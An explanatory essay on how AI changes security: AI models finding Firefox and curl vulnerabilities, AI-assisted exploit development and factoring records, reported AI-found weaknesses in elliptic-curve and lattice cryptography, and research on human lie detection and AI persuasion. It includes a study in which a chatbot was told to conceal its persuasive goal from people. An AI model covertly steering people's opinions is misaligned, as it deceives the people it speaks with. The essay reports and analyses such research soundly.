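In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic worked with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic reports that the model found its first vulnerability, a use-after-free, after 20 minutes. By the time people had checked and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

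In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of these were high severity, 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Firefox releases that month fixed 423 security bugs in all, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Two of the bugs Mozilla fixed that spring were 15 and 20 years old.

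The increase from 22 to 271 doesn't measure how much better Mythos is than Opus, because Mozilla also changed its method. Its engineers built a system that ran many copies of a model at once, each searching a particular file. The models could write and run test cases to check whether a suspected flaw was real. Opus also found many new flaws with an early version of this system. Mozilla says switching to better models improved every stage of the work, but it gives no figures for the two models searching the same files on the same budget.

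The numbers are also hard to compare over time. Software makers usually register vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called CVE. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs found by its own staff under three CVE entries. It has since begun to publish a separate entry for each bug, so the number of entries would rise sharply even if the number of bugs stayed the same. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, add that companies don't have to register flaws they discover themselves. Mozilla has also released Firefox more often since September, so each release would contain fewer fixes even if Mozilla fixed bugs at the same rate.

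Severity ratings differ between projects too. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it causes certain kinds of memory error, without checking whether an attacker could use it. The curl team lowers its rating when an attack seems very unlikely.

### Mozilla's three claims

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which announced the 271 fixes, made three claims about them. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.)

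- An elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws.
- Future models won't reveal new kinds of flaw that people can't comprehend.
- The number of flaws is finite, and defenders can now find them all.

Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (October 2026) is consistent with the first claim. It lists at least 20 high-impact flaws. At least nine were use-after-free errors, and most of the others were also of familiar kinds.

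But once somebody has explained a flaw, it is easy to say that a researcher could have found it. Researchers had 20 years to find the oldest of these bugs and didn't. Mozilla has long experience of the best researchers' work, so it can judge whether they are capable of the reasoning involved, but not how many of the 271 bugs they would have found in practice. A fair test would give experts files with undisclosed flaws, the same tools and plenty of time. They would have to work without AI, which is now unusual. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in recent months.

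Mozilla bases its second claim on how people write software. Programmers divide Firefox into modules so that they can reason about each part, which should keep its flaws comprehensible too. The most serious curl flaw of the autumn supports this. An Anthropic researcher reported it on 15 September after using the company's new scanner (Stenberg, 2026, *A UAF turned RCE*). The curl team confirmed it within hours, and Stenberg later explained it in a short article with a diagram. It was another use-after-free and only the third curl flaw since 2021 rated high severity, although Stenberg thinks a real attack would most likely just cause a crash.

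If a model found a flaw that people couldn't understand, they would probably notice, because the test case would crash the program every time and they would be unable to work out why. Stenberg wrote in May that AI tools had found only new instances of known kinds of error, and the autumn flaws in both projects fit that description. Mozilla thinks its claim could stop being true if AI writes more of the code, because programs and their flaws could become too complicated for people to understand.

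### Is the supply running out?

The third claim is partly true by definition, since a program of fixed length can contain only a finite number of mistakes. It is more useful to ask whether searches have started to run out of flaws to find.

In May 2026 curl seemed to have few vulnerabilities left to find. Somebody with access to Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on the blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that the curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others described documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan found no memory-safety flaws, such as use-after-free. Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

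Since then, curl has published far more vulnerabilities than usual. The October and December figures come from the 16 October 2026 and 5 December issues of Stenberg's *Daniel's week*.

| curl release | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 24 June | 18 |
| 2 September | 9 |
| 14 October | 24 |
| 9 December (planned) | 19 so far |

All nine September flaws, including two use-after-free flaws, were in versions of curl from 2025 or earlier, so the May scan must have missed them or failed to recognise them as vulnerabilities. The short list in May therefore reflected the limits of that scan more than the state of the code. At the end of May, the curl team thought the year's total might reach 55. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 18 September 2026 put the number already published at 45, and the October and December releases would bring it to 88.

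There are some signs of a slowdown. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026, curl received eight new reports that week and confirmed none as vulnerabilities. In early November, Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 findings at once, and the team accepted only five, all of low severity. But the team had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the decline.

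How many flaws there are to find depends heavily on that standard. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says there is an "almost infinite number" of ways to combine curl's options, and that AI models keep finding combinations that do something unexpected but that nobody is likely to use. If all of these count as flaws, the supply may never run out in practice. Flaws that could hurt someone are much rarer and may be running out, but the September discovery makes it too early to say that defenders can find them all.

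Comparing independent searches would give a better idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with five in common. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so perhaps it has found a quarter of all flaws, which would make the total about 60. Together the teams have found 30, which leaves about 30 more. This estimate would be too low if both teams used similar models, because they would tend to find and miss the same flaws. The method also works only for a fixed version of the code, since each new version may add flaws.

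### Insight, patience, speed and copies

The flaws that AI models found in Firefox and curl show that the models are very useful for this work, but not how much of their advantage comes from intelligence. The models also work faster and more persistently than people, and many copies can run at once.

Insight plays a part. Stenberg says that AI tools can notice when a comment in the code describes something the code doesn't do. They can also tell when curl breaks the rules of an internet protocol or misuses software written by others. Older tools generally couldn't do this. Some of this ability comes from broad knowledge, as in medical diagnosis, because few programmers know all the protocols and outside software that curl uses.

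AI tools are much worse at telling which bugs are dangerous. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45 findings from November, all of which the scanner had called vulnerabilities:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the findings, 91 per cent were real problems, but only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities. The one completely wrong finding described the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it was meant to prevent. People who report bugs, like machines, find it hard to tell which ones are dangerous.

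Patience probably explains many of the discoveries. Few people would test thousands of strange combinations of curl's options, and Stenberg notes that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into. Anthropic's first search of Firefox covered nearly 6,000 files. But patience wasn't always enough. The 15-year-old Firefox bug appeared only when rare conditions in distant parts of the browser occurred together.

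Running a weaker model faster or in many copies can make up for some of its lack of insight, because many attempts by a weaker model may find much the same flaws as a few by a stronger one. This works only if test cases can rule out the false alarms, and only for flaws that the weaker model has some chance of recognising.

The curl record suggests that effort and method matter a great deal. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers from the security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with their own AI tools. Their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else's, while the May scan with Mythos led to one. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because a year's work by skilled people should find more than one scan, but it does show that a determined team can find more than a famous model.

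### A clearer jump in exploiting flaws

To use a flaw, an attacker has to develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, found a clear jump in developing exploits but not in finding flaws.

Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well models could exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's own tests also suggest a large change. A few months earlier, Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws the model had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, but exploited only two of the flaws, and only because Anthropic had turned off some of the browser's protections.

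The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May, 21 large organisations published 262 per cent more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations securing their software. They might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model. Epoch AI says there were no suitable tests for comparing models' ability to find flaws, because the existing ones were too easy.

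Epoch AI also treated the May scan of curl as a sign that earlier AI tools had found whatever Mythos could find. That was reasonable in June, but the September releases showed that many flaws had remained. The scan may have been too brief to show what Mythos could do.

According to Epoch AI, Mythos's main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Successfully exploiting a suspected flaw is good evidence that the flaw is real. Stenberg's table suggests that judging severity is still difficult, although he doesn't know which model Anthropic's scanner uses.

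### Why one flaw can be enough

An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that an attacker could use. The defender has a chance *D* of finding and fixing each one, and the attacker then has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one that is left. If all these chances are independent, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is

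1 − (1 − 0.1(1 − *D*))^100

| Share the defender fixes (per cent) | Attacker's chance of finding a flaw (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99 |
| 90 | 63 |
| 99 | 10 |
| 99.9 | 1 |

A defender who fixes nine flaws in ten is therefore still more likely than not to leave one that the attacker finds. As with other threats where a single miss can be enough to cause harm, small improvements matter most when the defender is already very good. Attackers often need several flaws to break into a browser such as Firefox, because it runs websites in a "sandbox" that limits the damage from a single flaw. That makes attacks harder, but the defender still has to find many more flaws than the attacker.

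Mozilla nevertheless thinks that making flaws easier to find will favour defenders. In the past, an attacker could spend months of expert work finding one flaw, but no defender could put that much work into every part of a program. If a machine can easily find every flaw an expert could, the defender can search the whole program first. An attacker with the same tools would then find mostly flaws that the defender has already fixed. If both find exactly the same flaws, none are left for the attacker, however many the program had to begin with. As long as the code doesn't change, each fix also permanently reduces the number of flaws left to find.

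This argument depends on defenders fixing flaws as quickly as they find them. Searching for flaws has become so cheap that checking the findings often costs more, which is the reverse of the usual relationship. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, having engineers review them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone fixed a flaw.

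Many projects don't have enough people to deal with reported flaws. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, while curl relies on a small team whose members say they are overloaded. Two weeks after receiving the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, the curl team had not yet fixed 11 of the bugs. Even a quick fix doesn't protect a device if its owner never installs it. An old television or printer may keep running a version of curl with publicly known flaws.

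Better exploits make these delays more dangerous. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, software makers and users would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a similar warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. The agencies no longer think it is possible to keep malicious users from getting such abilities. Making flaws easier to find may therefore help a company like Mozilla but put people whose software nobody maintains at greater risk.

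Programmers can sometimes remove a whole kind of flaw without recognising each instance. Researchers had found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox that relied on the same weakness in its design. Mozilla changed the design instead of blocking them one at a time. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw that the models had tried that route many times and failed.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most use-after-free errors in a similar way. Stenberg thinks such a language would probably have prevented curl's high-severity flaw, but that rewriting curl would take enormous effort and introduce new problems. Mozilla uses Rust for parts of Firefox but can't stop all other work to replace decades of older code. The curl team has chosen a smaller change, in which the code increasingly stores an identifier for each transfer instead of a memory address and looks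 up the address each time it needs it. This is slightly slower, but it makes the program much less likely to use memory it has already freed.

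## Encryption: protection that intelligence cannot break and protection that it might

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a secret number, can read it. Even if the encryption software had no flaws, an eavesdropper could still try to work out the message from its scrambled form. Cryptographers assume that the eavesdropper knows the method of scrambling, called the cipher, and lacks only the key. How much intelligence helps the eavesdropper then depends on the cipher.

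### The one-time pad

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob one letter, Y for yes or N for no. They number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and secretly agree on a random number in the same range, say 9. To send Y, which is number 24, Alice adds 9 and gets 33. That is past the end of the alphabet, so she subtracts 26 and sends letter 7, which is H. Bob reverses the steps and gets Y.

An eavesdropper sees only H. The message is Y if the key is 9 and N if the key is 20. Each of the 26 keys turns H back into a different letter, and all the keys were equally likely, so H fits every possible message equally well.

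The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that nobody can do better than this. Suppose the eavesdropper already gave Y a 70 per cent chance and N a 30 per cent chance. The chance that Alice chose Y and it was encrypted as H is 0.7 × 1/26, and for N it is 0.3 × 1/26. The ratio is still 70 to 30, so seeing H doesn't change the odds. A cleverer eavesdropper might have started with a better guess about what Alice would say, but couldn't improve it by studying the H.

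This cipher is called the one-time pad, and the proof covers messages of any length if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never used again. Trying every key doesn't help, because the eavesdropper can't tell which result is right. A ten-letter message has about 1.4 × 10^14 possible keys, and together they produce every string of ten letters, including ATTACKSOON and RETREATNOW.

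This protection fails if Alice reuses the key. If she uses 9 again to encrypt N, she sends W, which is 22. The eavesdropper subtracts 22 from 7 and gets −15, or 11 after adding 26. That is also the difference between Y and N, because the key cancels out. Only 26 of the 676 possible pairs of letters differ by 11. Over a long message, few pairs of English sentences fit all the differences, and a good codebreaker can often find the right pair. Soviet officials reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read parts of many messages.

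The older Vigenère cipher reuses its key by design, adding the same short keyword over and over. Quanta Magazine (2022) recounts that in 1868 the mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, called it "unbreakable". Mathematicians had failed to break it for more than three centuries. But Friedrich Kasiski, a German infantry officer, had published a way to break it five years earlier, in a book that few people noticed.

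### RSA and the factors of 3233

A one-time pad is useless for buying something from a new website, because the shop and the customer would first have to exchange a long key in secret. Public-key encryption avoids this. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps a second key for unscrambling it. RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is the best-known example. With toy numbers, Bob sets it up like this:

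1. He picks two prime numbers, 53 and 61, and multiplies them to get 3233.
2. He subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results: 52 × 60 = 3120.
3. He picks a number that shares no factor with 3120, such as 7, and publishes 3233 and 7.
4. He finds a number that gives one more than a multiple of 3120 when multiplied by 7. It is 1783, because 7 × 1783 = 12,481 and 4 × 3120 = 12,480. He keeps 1783 secret.

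To send E, the fifth letter, Alice calculates 5^7 = 78,125 and divides by 3233. The remainder is 533, which she sends. Bob raises 533 to the power 1783, divides by 3233 and gets a remainder of 5.

The eavesdropper knows 3233, 7 and 533, and only one message fits them. Anyone who can split 3233 into 53 and 61 can repeat Bob's steps and find 1783. So unlike with the pad, the eavesdropper has all the information needed, and only the difficulty of the calculation protects the message. Trying the primes in order finds 53 on the sixteenth attempt. That method would be hopeless against the product in a standard RSA key, which has 2,048 binary digits (bits), or 617 ordinary digits.

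One better method is to look for a square number that exceeds 3233 by another square. The first square above 3233 is 57² = 3249, which exceeds it by 16, or 4². Therefore 3233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61. This takes one attempt instead of sixteen, but it is quick only when the two primes are close together, which programmers can easily avoid. Still, nobody has proved that a quick method for all products of two primes is impossible. As AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains, all public-key encryption rests on the unproven assumption that some operations are easier to do than to undo.

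### More machines, same method

One way to get better at factoring is to run a known method on more or faster machines. Researchers have competed since 1991 to factor a published list of RSA numbers. The table uses figures from *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records. A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, so a year of work on one isn't comparable to a year on an ordinary processor core.

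| Date | Size (bits) | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 829 | about 2,700 core-years |
| September 2026 | 862 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| September 2026 | 896 | about 30 GPU-years |

Eric Lu of the company Cognition set the 862-bit record, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke it 16 days later. Both used AI agents to adapt existing software to GPUs. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes Weis's run on idle machines. The underlying method was still the number field sieve, which researchers had used in 2020. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

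The AI agents made a real difference, since nobody had announced a new record for six years. But this kind of progress helps little against longer keys. By the usual formula for the method's running time, an 896-bit number takes only about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. Compared with the 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit one would take about 30 times as much work, which is within reach of a company with a large data centre. A 2,048-bit one would take about 35 billion times as much, or roughly a trillion GPU-years, which is a million years on a million GPUs. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, as it has in weather forecasting, a 35-billion-fold increase would take more than 50 years.

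Defenders can also offset faster machines by using longer keys. Switching from a 1,024-bit key to a 2,048-bit one multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion, but the legitimate user's by only about eight.

### A new method

The other way to improve is to discover a faster method, and there is no formula for how much that could help. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption used online (Anthropic, 2026). These faults are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods or name the ciphers.

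Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged organisations to replace older ciphers faster. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) used this advice to work out which ciphers were probably affected. He notes that the agency told people to look for several types of encryption, including the most common elliptic curves, but not RSA. Elliptic-curve encryption is another public-key method, based on a different hard problem, and most browsers and messaging apps include its 256-bit versions. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness is indeed in elliptic curves.

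There are only rumours about how serious it is. Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength in "bits of security". Breaking a cipher with 128 bits takes about as much work as trying every 128-bit key, and each bit lost halves the work. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on speculation that 256-bit curves now offer 85 bits of security instead of 128, which would make them about nine trillion times easier to break. Cook estimates that the energy for one attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion, so an attack would be worthwhile only against very valuable targets.

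If the rumour is right, one discovery helped attackers far more than six years of better engineering helped people factor RSA numbers. Defenders can again respond with longer keys, since a 384-bit curve would have the 128 bits of security that people once expected from a 256-bit one. But longer keys won't protect messages already sent, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

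Defenders also can't tell whether somebody has already found a better method and kept quiet, because decades of published failures are weak evidence about what people have discovered in secret. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known about the weakness for a decade, because it dropped 256-bit curves from its approved methods in 2015. That is only speculation, and the agency could have wanted a wider safety margin.

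AI had already weakened another cipher, HAWK, in July 2026. HAWK was a candidate for a future digital signature standard (digital signatures show who sent a message). *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) reports that an attack found by AI roughly halved HAWK's bits of security. The discovery did no harm because nobody was relying on HAWK yet, and this is a good reason to have capable reasoners attack a cipher before people depend on it.

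### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists have also tried to work out how hard some problems are in general. One of the most studied is a logic problem called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) describes it using switches. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the position named for it. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

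Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Researchers have found methods that avoid trying every setting, but the work still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that it always will. Roughly, any method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest problems with *n* switches, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

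Nobody had proved this. Beame (2024) explains in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that people found it reasonable because the best algorithms barely improved on brute force after more than 50 years of effort. Dodgson had trusted the Vigenère cipher for a similar reason. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had each refuted the hypothesis by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

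OpenAI's proof passed the proof checker Lean, but Impagliazzo said the first version he received was completely unreadable. He, Paturi and the computer scientist Ryan Williams helped produce a clearer version before OpenAI published it. A computer could check this proof before people could follow it, and people then made progress in understanding it, as Deutsch would expect.

A slower-growing exponent doesn't necessarily make a method useful. Suppose an old method takes 2^(*n*/10) steps and a new one takes 2^(100√*n*). These formulas are invented, but they show the problem:

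| Switches (*n*) | Steps, old method | Steps, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2^1,000 | 2^10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^100,000 | 2^100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 2^10,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 |

The new method is faster only above a million switches, where neither method could ever finish. In the real case, Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 switches, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

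The refutation has little direct effect on RSA, whose security never depended on the hypothesis. Factoring can be turned into a 3-SAT problem, with switches for the digits of the unknown primes and rules that make them multiply to the right number. But the running time of the number field sieve already grows more slowly than exponentially. Doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits raises the exponent of that running time from about 87 to about 117, whereas exponential growth would raise it to about 174.

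The hypothesis is more closely connected to newer ciphers. Future quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic curves, so the US standards institute NIST has chosen "post-quantum" replacements. The main ones depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. CIRG is a group of cryptographers who review possible breaks. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions new attacks, based on the refutation, on some lattice problems. It describes the attacks as only "slightly subexponential" and recommends continuing the move to the new standards.

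CIRG's statement is mainly about a different attack on lattices, which Anthropic published in November. That attack needs a large quantum computer, and even against the smallest versions of the standards it would take far more than 2^1,000 steps. Older attacks take far fewer steps, though they are also impractical. The new result matters because it shows that security would grow more slowly than expected if designers enlarged the ciphers in a certain way. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the ciphers in use any easier to break. It recommends combining ciphers that depend on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace a cipher quickly.

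OpenAI seems to take the possibility of a practical break seriously. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The refutation doesn't overturn the general assumption that some problems are hard, but it gives people less reason to trust any particular version of that assumption just because experts have failed to disprove it.

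### Is finding really harder than checking?

Answers to factoring and 3-SAT problems are easy to check. Anyone can multiply two primes, or go through the rules and see whether a setting of the switches satisfies them. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose proposed answers are quick to check (the class NP) is also quick to solve (the class P). "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Aaronson rephrases the question as whether there are cases where trying an exponential number of possibilities one by one is essentially the best anyone can do.

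Most computer scientists think that finding a solution is harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger claim, so it could be false even if they are right. For example, a method that takes 2^√*n* steps is faster than exponential, but for a problem of size one million it needs about 10^301 steps, compared with 10^18 for a method that takes *n*³ steps. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation neither proves that P equals NP nor provides a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

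Knowing whether P equals NP might matter less to encryption than it seems to. If P equalled NP, there would be a "quick" way to factor, but it might take *n*^100 steps. For a 2,048-bit key that is 2^1,100 steps, far more than the number field sieve needs. If P did not equal NP, some problems in NP would be hard, but factoring might not be one of them. A problem that is hard in its worst cases can also be easy in most others, but a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key.

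A proof that breaking a particular cipher takes a huge number of steps would limit how much intelligence could help, because even the most capable reasoner would have to carry out those steps. No one has such a proof for any public-key cipher. Many ciphers have "security proofs", but these show only that breaking the cipher would also solve some other problem that people believe is hard. They are still valuable, because cryptographers can concentrate on testing that one belief.

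The one-time pad would be safe even if P equalled NP, because a quick method for finding answers that pass a check doesn't help an eavesdropper who can't check whether a guessed message is correct.

### What a defence depends on

Other defences, like these ciphers, differ in whether greater intelligence could break them. Some depend on a proof. The proof that checkers is a draw guarantees that a player who follows the right strategy can't lose to any opponent. Others depend on information the attacker lacks. If the owner of a safe chose its three-digit combination by rolling dice, any burglar, however intelligent, would need about 500 attempts on average. If the owner used a birthday, a more intelligent burglar might guess it sooner.

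Many other defences depend on the belief that nobody is clever enough to get past them. A spare key under a flowerpot is safe only from burglars who don't think of looking there. RSA is a defence of the same kind, though it deserves far more trust because thousands of able people have tried and failed to break it. But their failure is much weaker evidence that a far more capable reasoner would also fail. Of the three kinds of defence, this is the only one that greater intelligence might defeat.

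The distinction applies only if the encryption is implemented correctly. A one-time pad is no longer secure if its keys aren't truly random, and even a perfect cipher can't protect a message if a software flaw lets an attacker copy the key from memory.

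## Recognising deception by a more capable speaker

People have long understood why and how others lie. Recognising a particular lie is much harder, and it may be harder still when the speaker is more intelligent than the listener. A codebreaker works on a message that stays the same, but a listener trying to spot a lie usually faces a speaker who can change the story in response to visible doubt.

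### How well people spot lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths, because people tend to believe what they hear.

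These experiments normally contain equal numbers of lies and truths (*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, 2025). If only one statement in ten were a lie and people judged as before, they would be right about 60 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent of the statements they called lies would be lies. Someone who believed every statement would be right 90 per cent of the time but would detect no lies.

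Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a further analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which the people who were best at detecting lies scored about 75 per cent, no higher than luck would produce. For example, if everyone had a 54 per cent chance of judging each statement correctly, about one person in twenty would get at least 15 out of 20 right.

If people barely differ in how accurately they detect lies, intelligence can't make much difference to that accuracy. Experience doesn't seem to help either. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Aamodt and Custer, professional lie catchers were right 55.5 per cent of the time on average, and other people 54.2 per cent. People also can't reliably tell when they are right. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found a correlation of only 0.04 between confidence and accuracy.

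*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether these results are poor because people look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs to find. The second explanation fitted better, so training people to look for different signs can't help much. Most of the error seems irreducible when people have only a stranger's words and manner to go on. A receipt or a second witness would help far more than a cleverer listener. But these experiments gave people little to compare a story with, so they don't test whether a very capable reasoner could find contradictions in a long and detailed account.

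### Fraudulent emails

The sender of a phishing email poses as a bank, employer or other trusted party to get a password or payment. The email gives the reader more to check than a stranger's face does, such as the sender's address and where the links lead.

In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 people to judge whether emails were legitimate and gave them a range of cognitive tests. One measured cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an answer that seems obvious. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection were less susceptible to phishing, though the effect was modest. People also made more mistakes when asked to decide quickly.

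Part of this advantage may come from checking more often. According to the review *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud*, people with high cognitive reflection are more inclined to verify information. If checking does explain part of the advantage, a simple rule such as always phoning the bank on the number printed on the card could give others much of the same benefit.

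A good test also has to include genuine emails, because otherwise someone who deletes everything would get a perfect score. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) designed a 40-email test that asks people what they would do with each message and counts both falling for frauds and rejecting genuine emails as mistakes.

A phishing attack on a large organisation can succeed by fooling just one employee. Suppose 200 employees receive the same email and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of rejecting it. The chance that all of them reject it is less than 2 per cent. If abler employees each had a 99 per cent chance, the chance that all of them reject it would still be only 13 per cent. A password manager, which fills in a password only on the website where the user saved it, can protect all 200 however convincing the email is.

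### Warning people in advance

Researchers have also tried teaching people how manipulation works before they encounter it, which they call psychological inoculation. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos, each about one manipulation technique, such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. In six randomised trials with 6,464 people and a YouTube study with 22,632, the videos made people better at recognising the techniques.

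Inoculation against misinformation has real but fairly small effects. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations. The average inoculated person would therefore find it less credible than about 64 per cent of uninoculated people do. Inoculation also raised the perceived credibility of true information by 0.20 standard deviations, so it didn't just make people distrust everything. It had no clear effect on whether people intended to share misinformation.

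The benefit of training people to resist misinformation fades unless they refresh it. In five experiments with 11,759 people, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* found that written and video lessons could still work after a month, while the effects of games faded sooner. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* found that the benefit of a 15-minute game had gone after two months, but lasted for three when researchers tested the players repeatedly.

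People can also be warned about a particular speaker. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. It moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98 per cent of people already knew that. A third group read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points.

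So even people who knew what the chatbot was trying to do changed their views half as much as people who had no warning. That isn't necessarily a failure to resist manipulation, because the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and some of its arguments may have deserved to change people's minds. The warning gave people a reason to be sceptical of everything the chatbot said, but it didn't give them a way to tell good arguments from bad ones.

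### Are more capable speakers more persuasive?

Most of the best evidence on this comes from experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 language models on 25,982 Americans. Some people read a short message about a political issue, written by a model or a human, and others read nothing. All then said how far they agreed with a position on the issue.

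The persuasiveness of a single message seemed to be levelling off as models grew larger. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by about 5.8 percentage points. Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of the time, was not significantly more persuasive than a model probably less than a fortieth of its size. On the best-fitting curve, making the largest models 100 times larger would add only 1.25 points. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on the subject, and the best models already did both perfectly.

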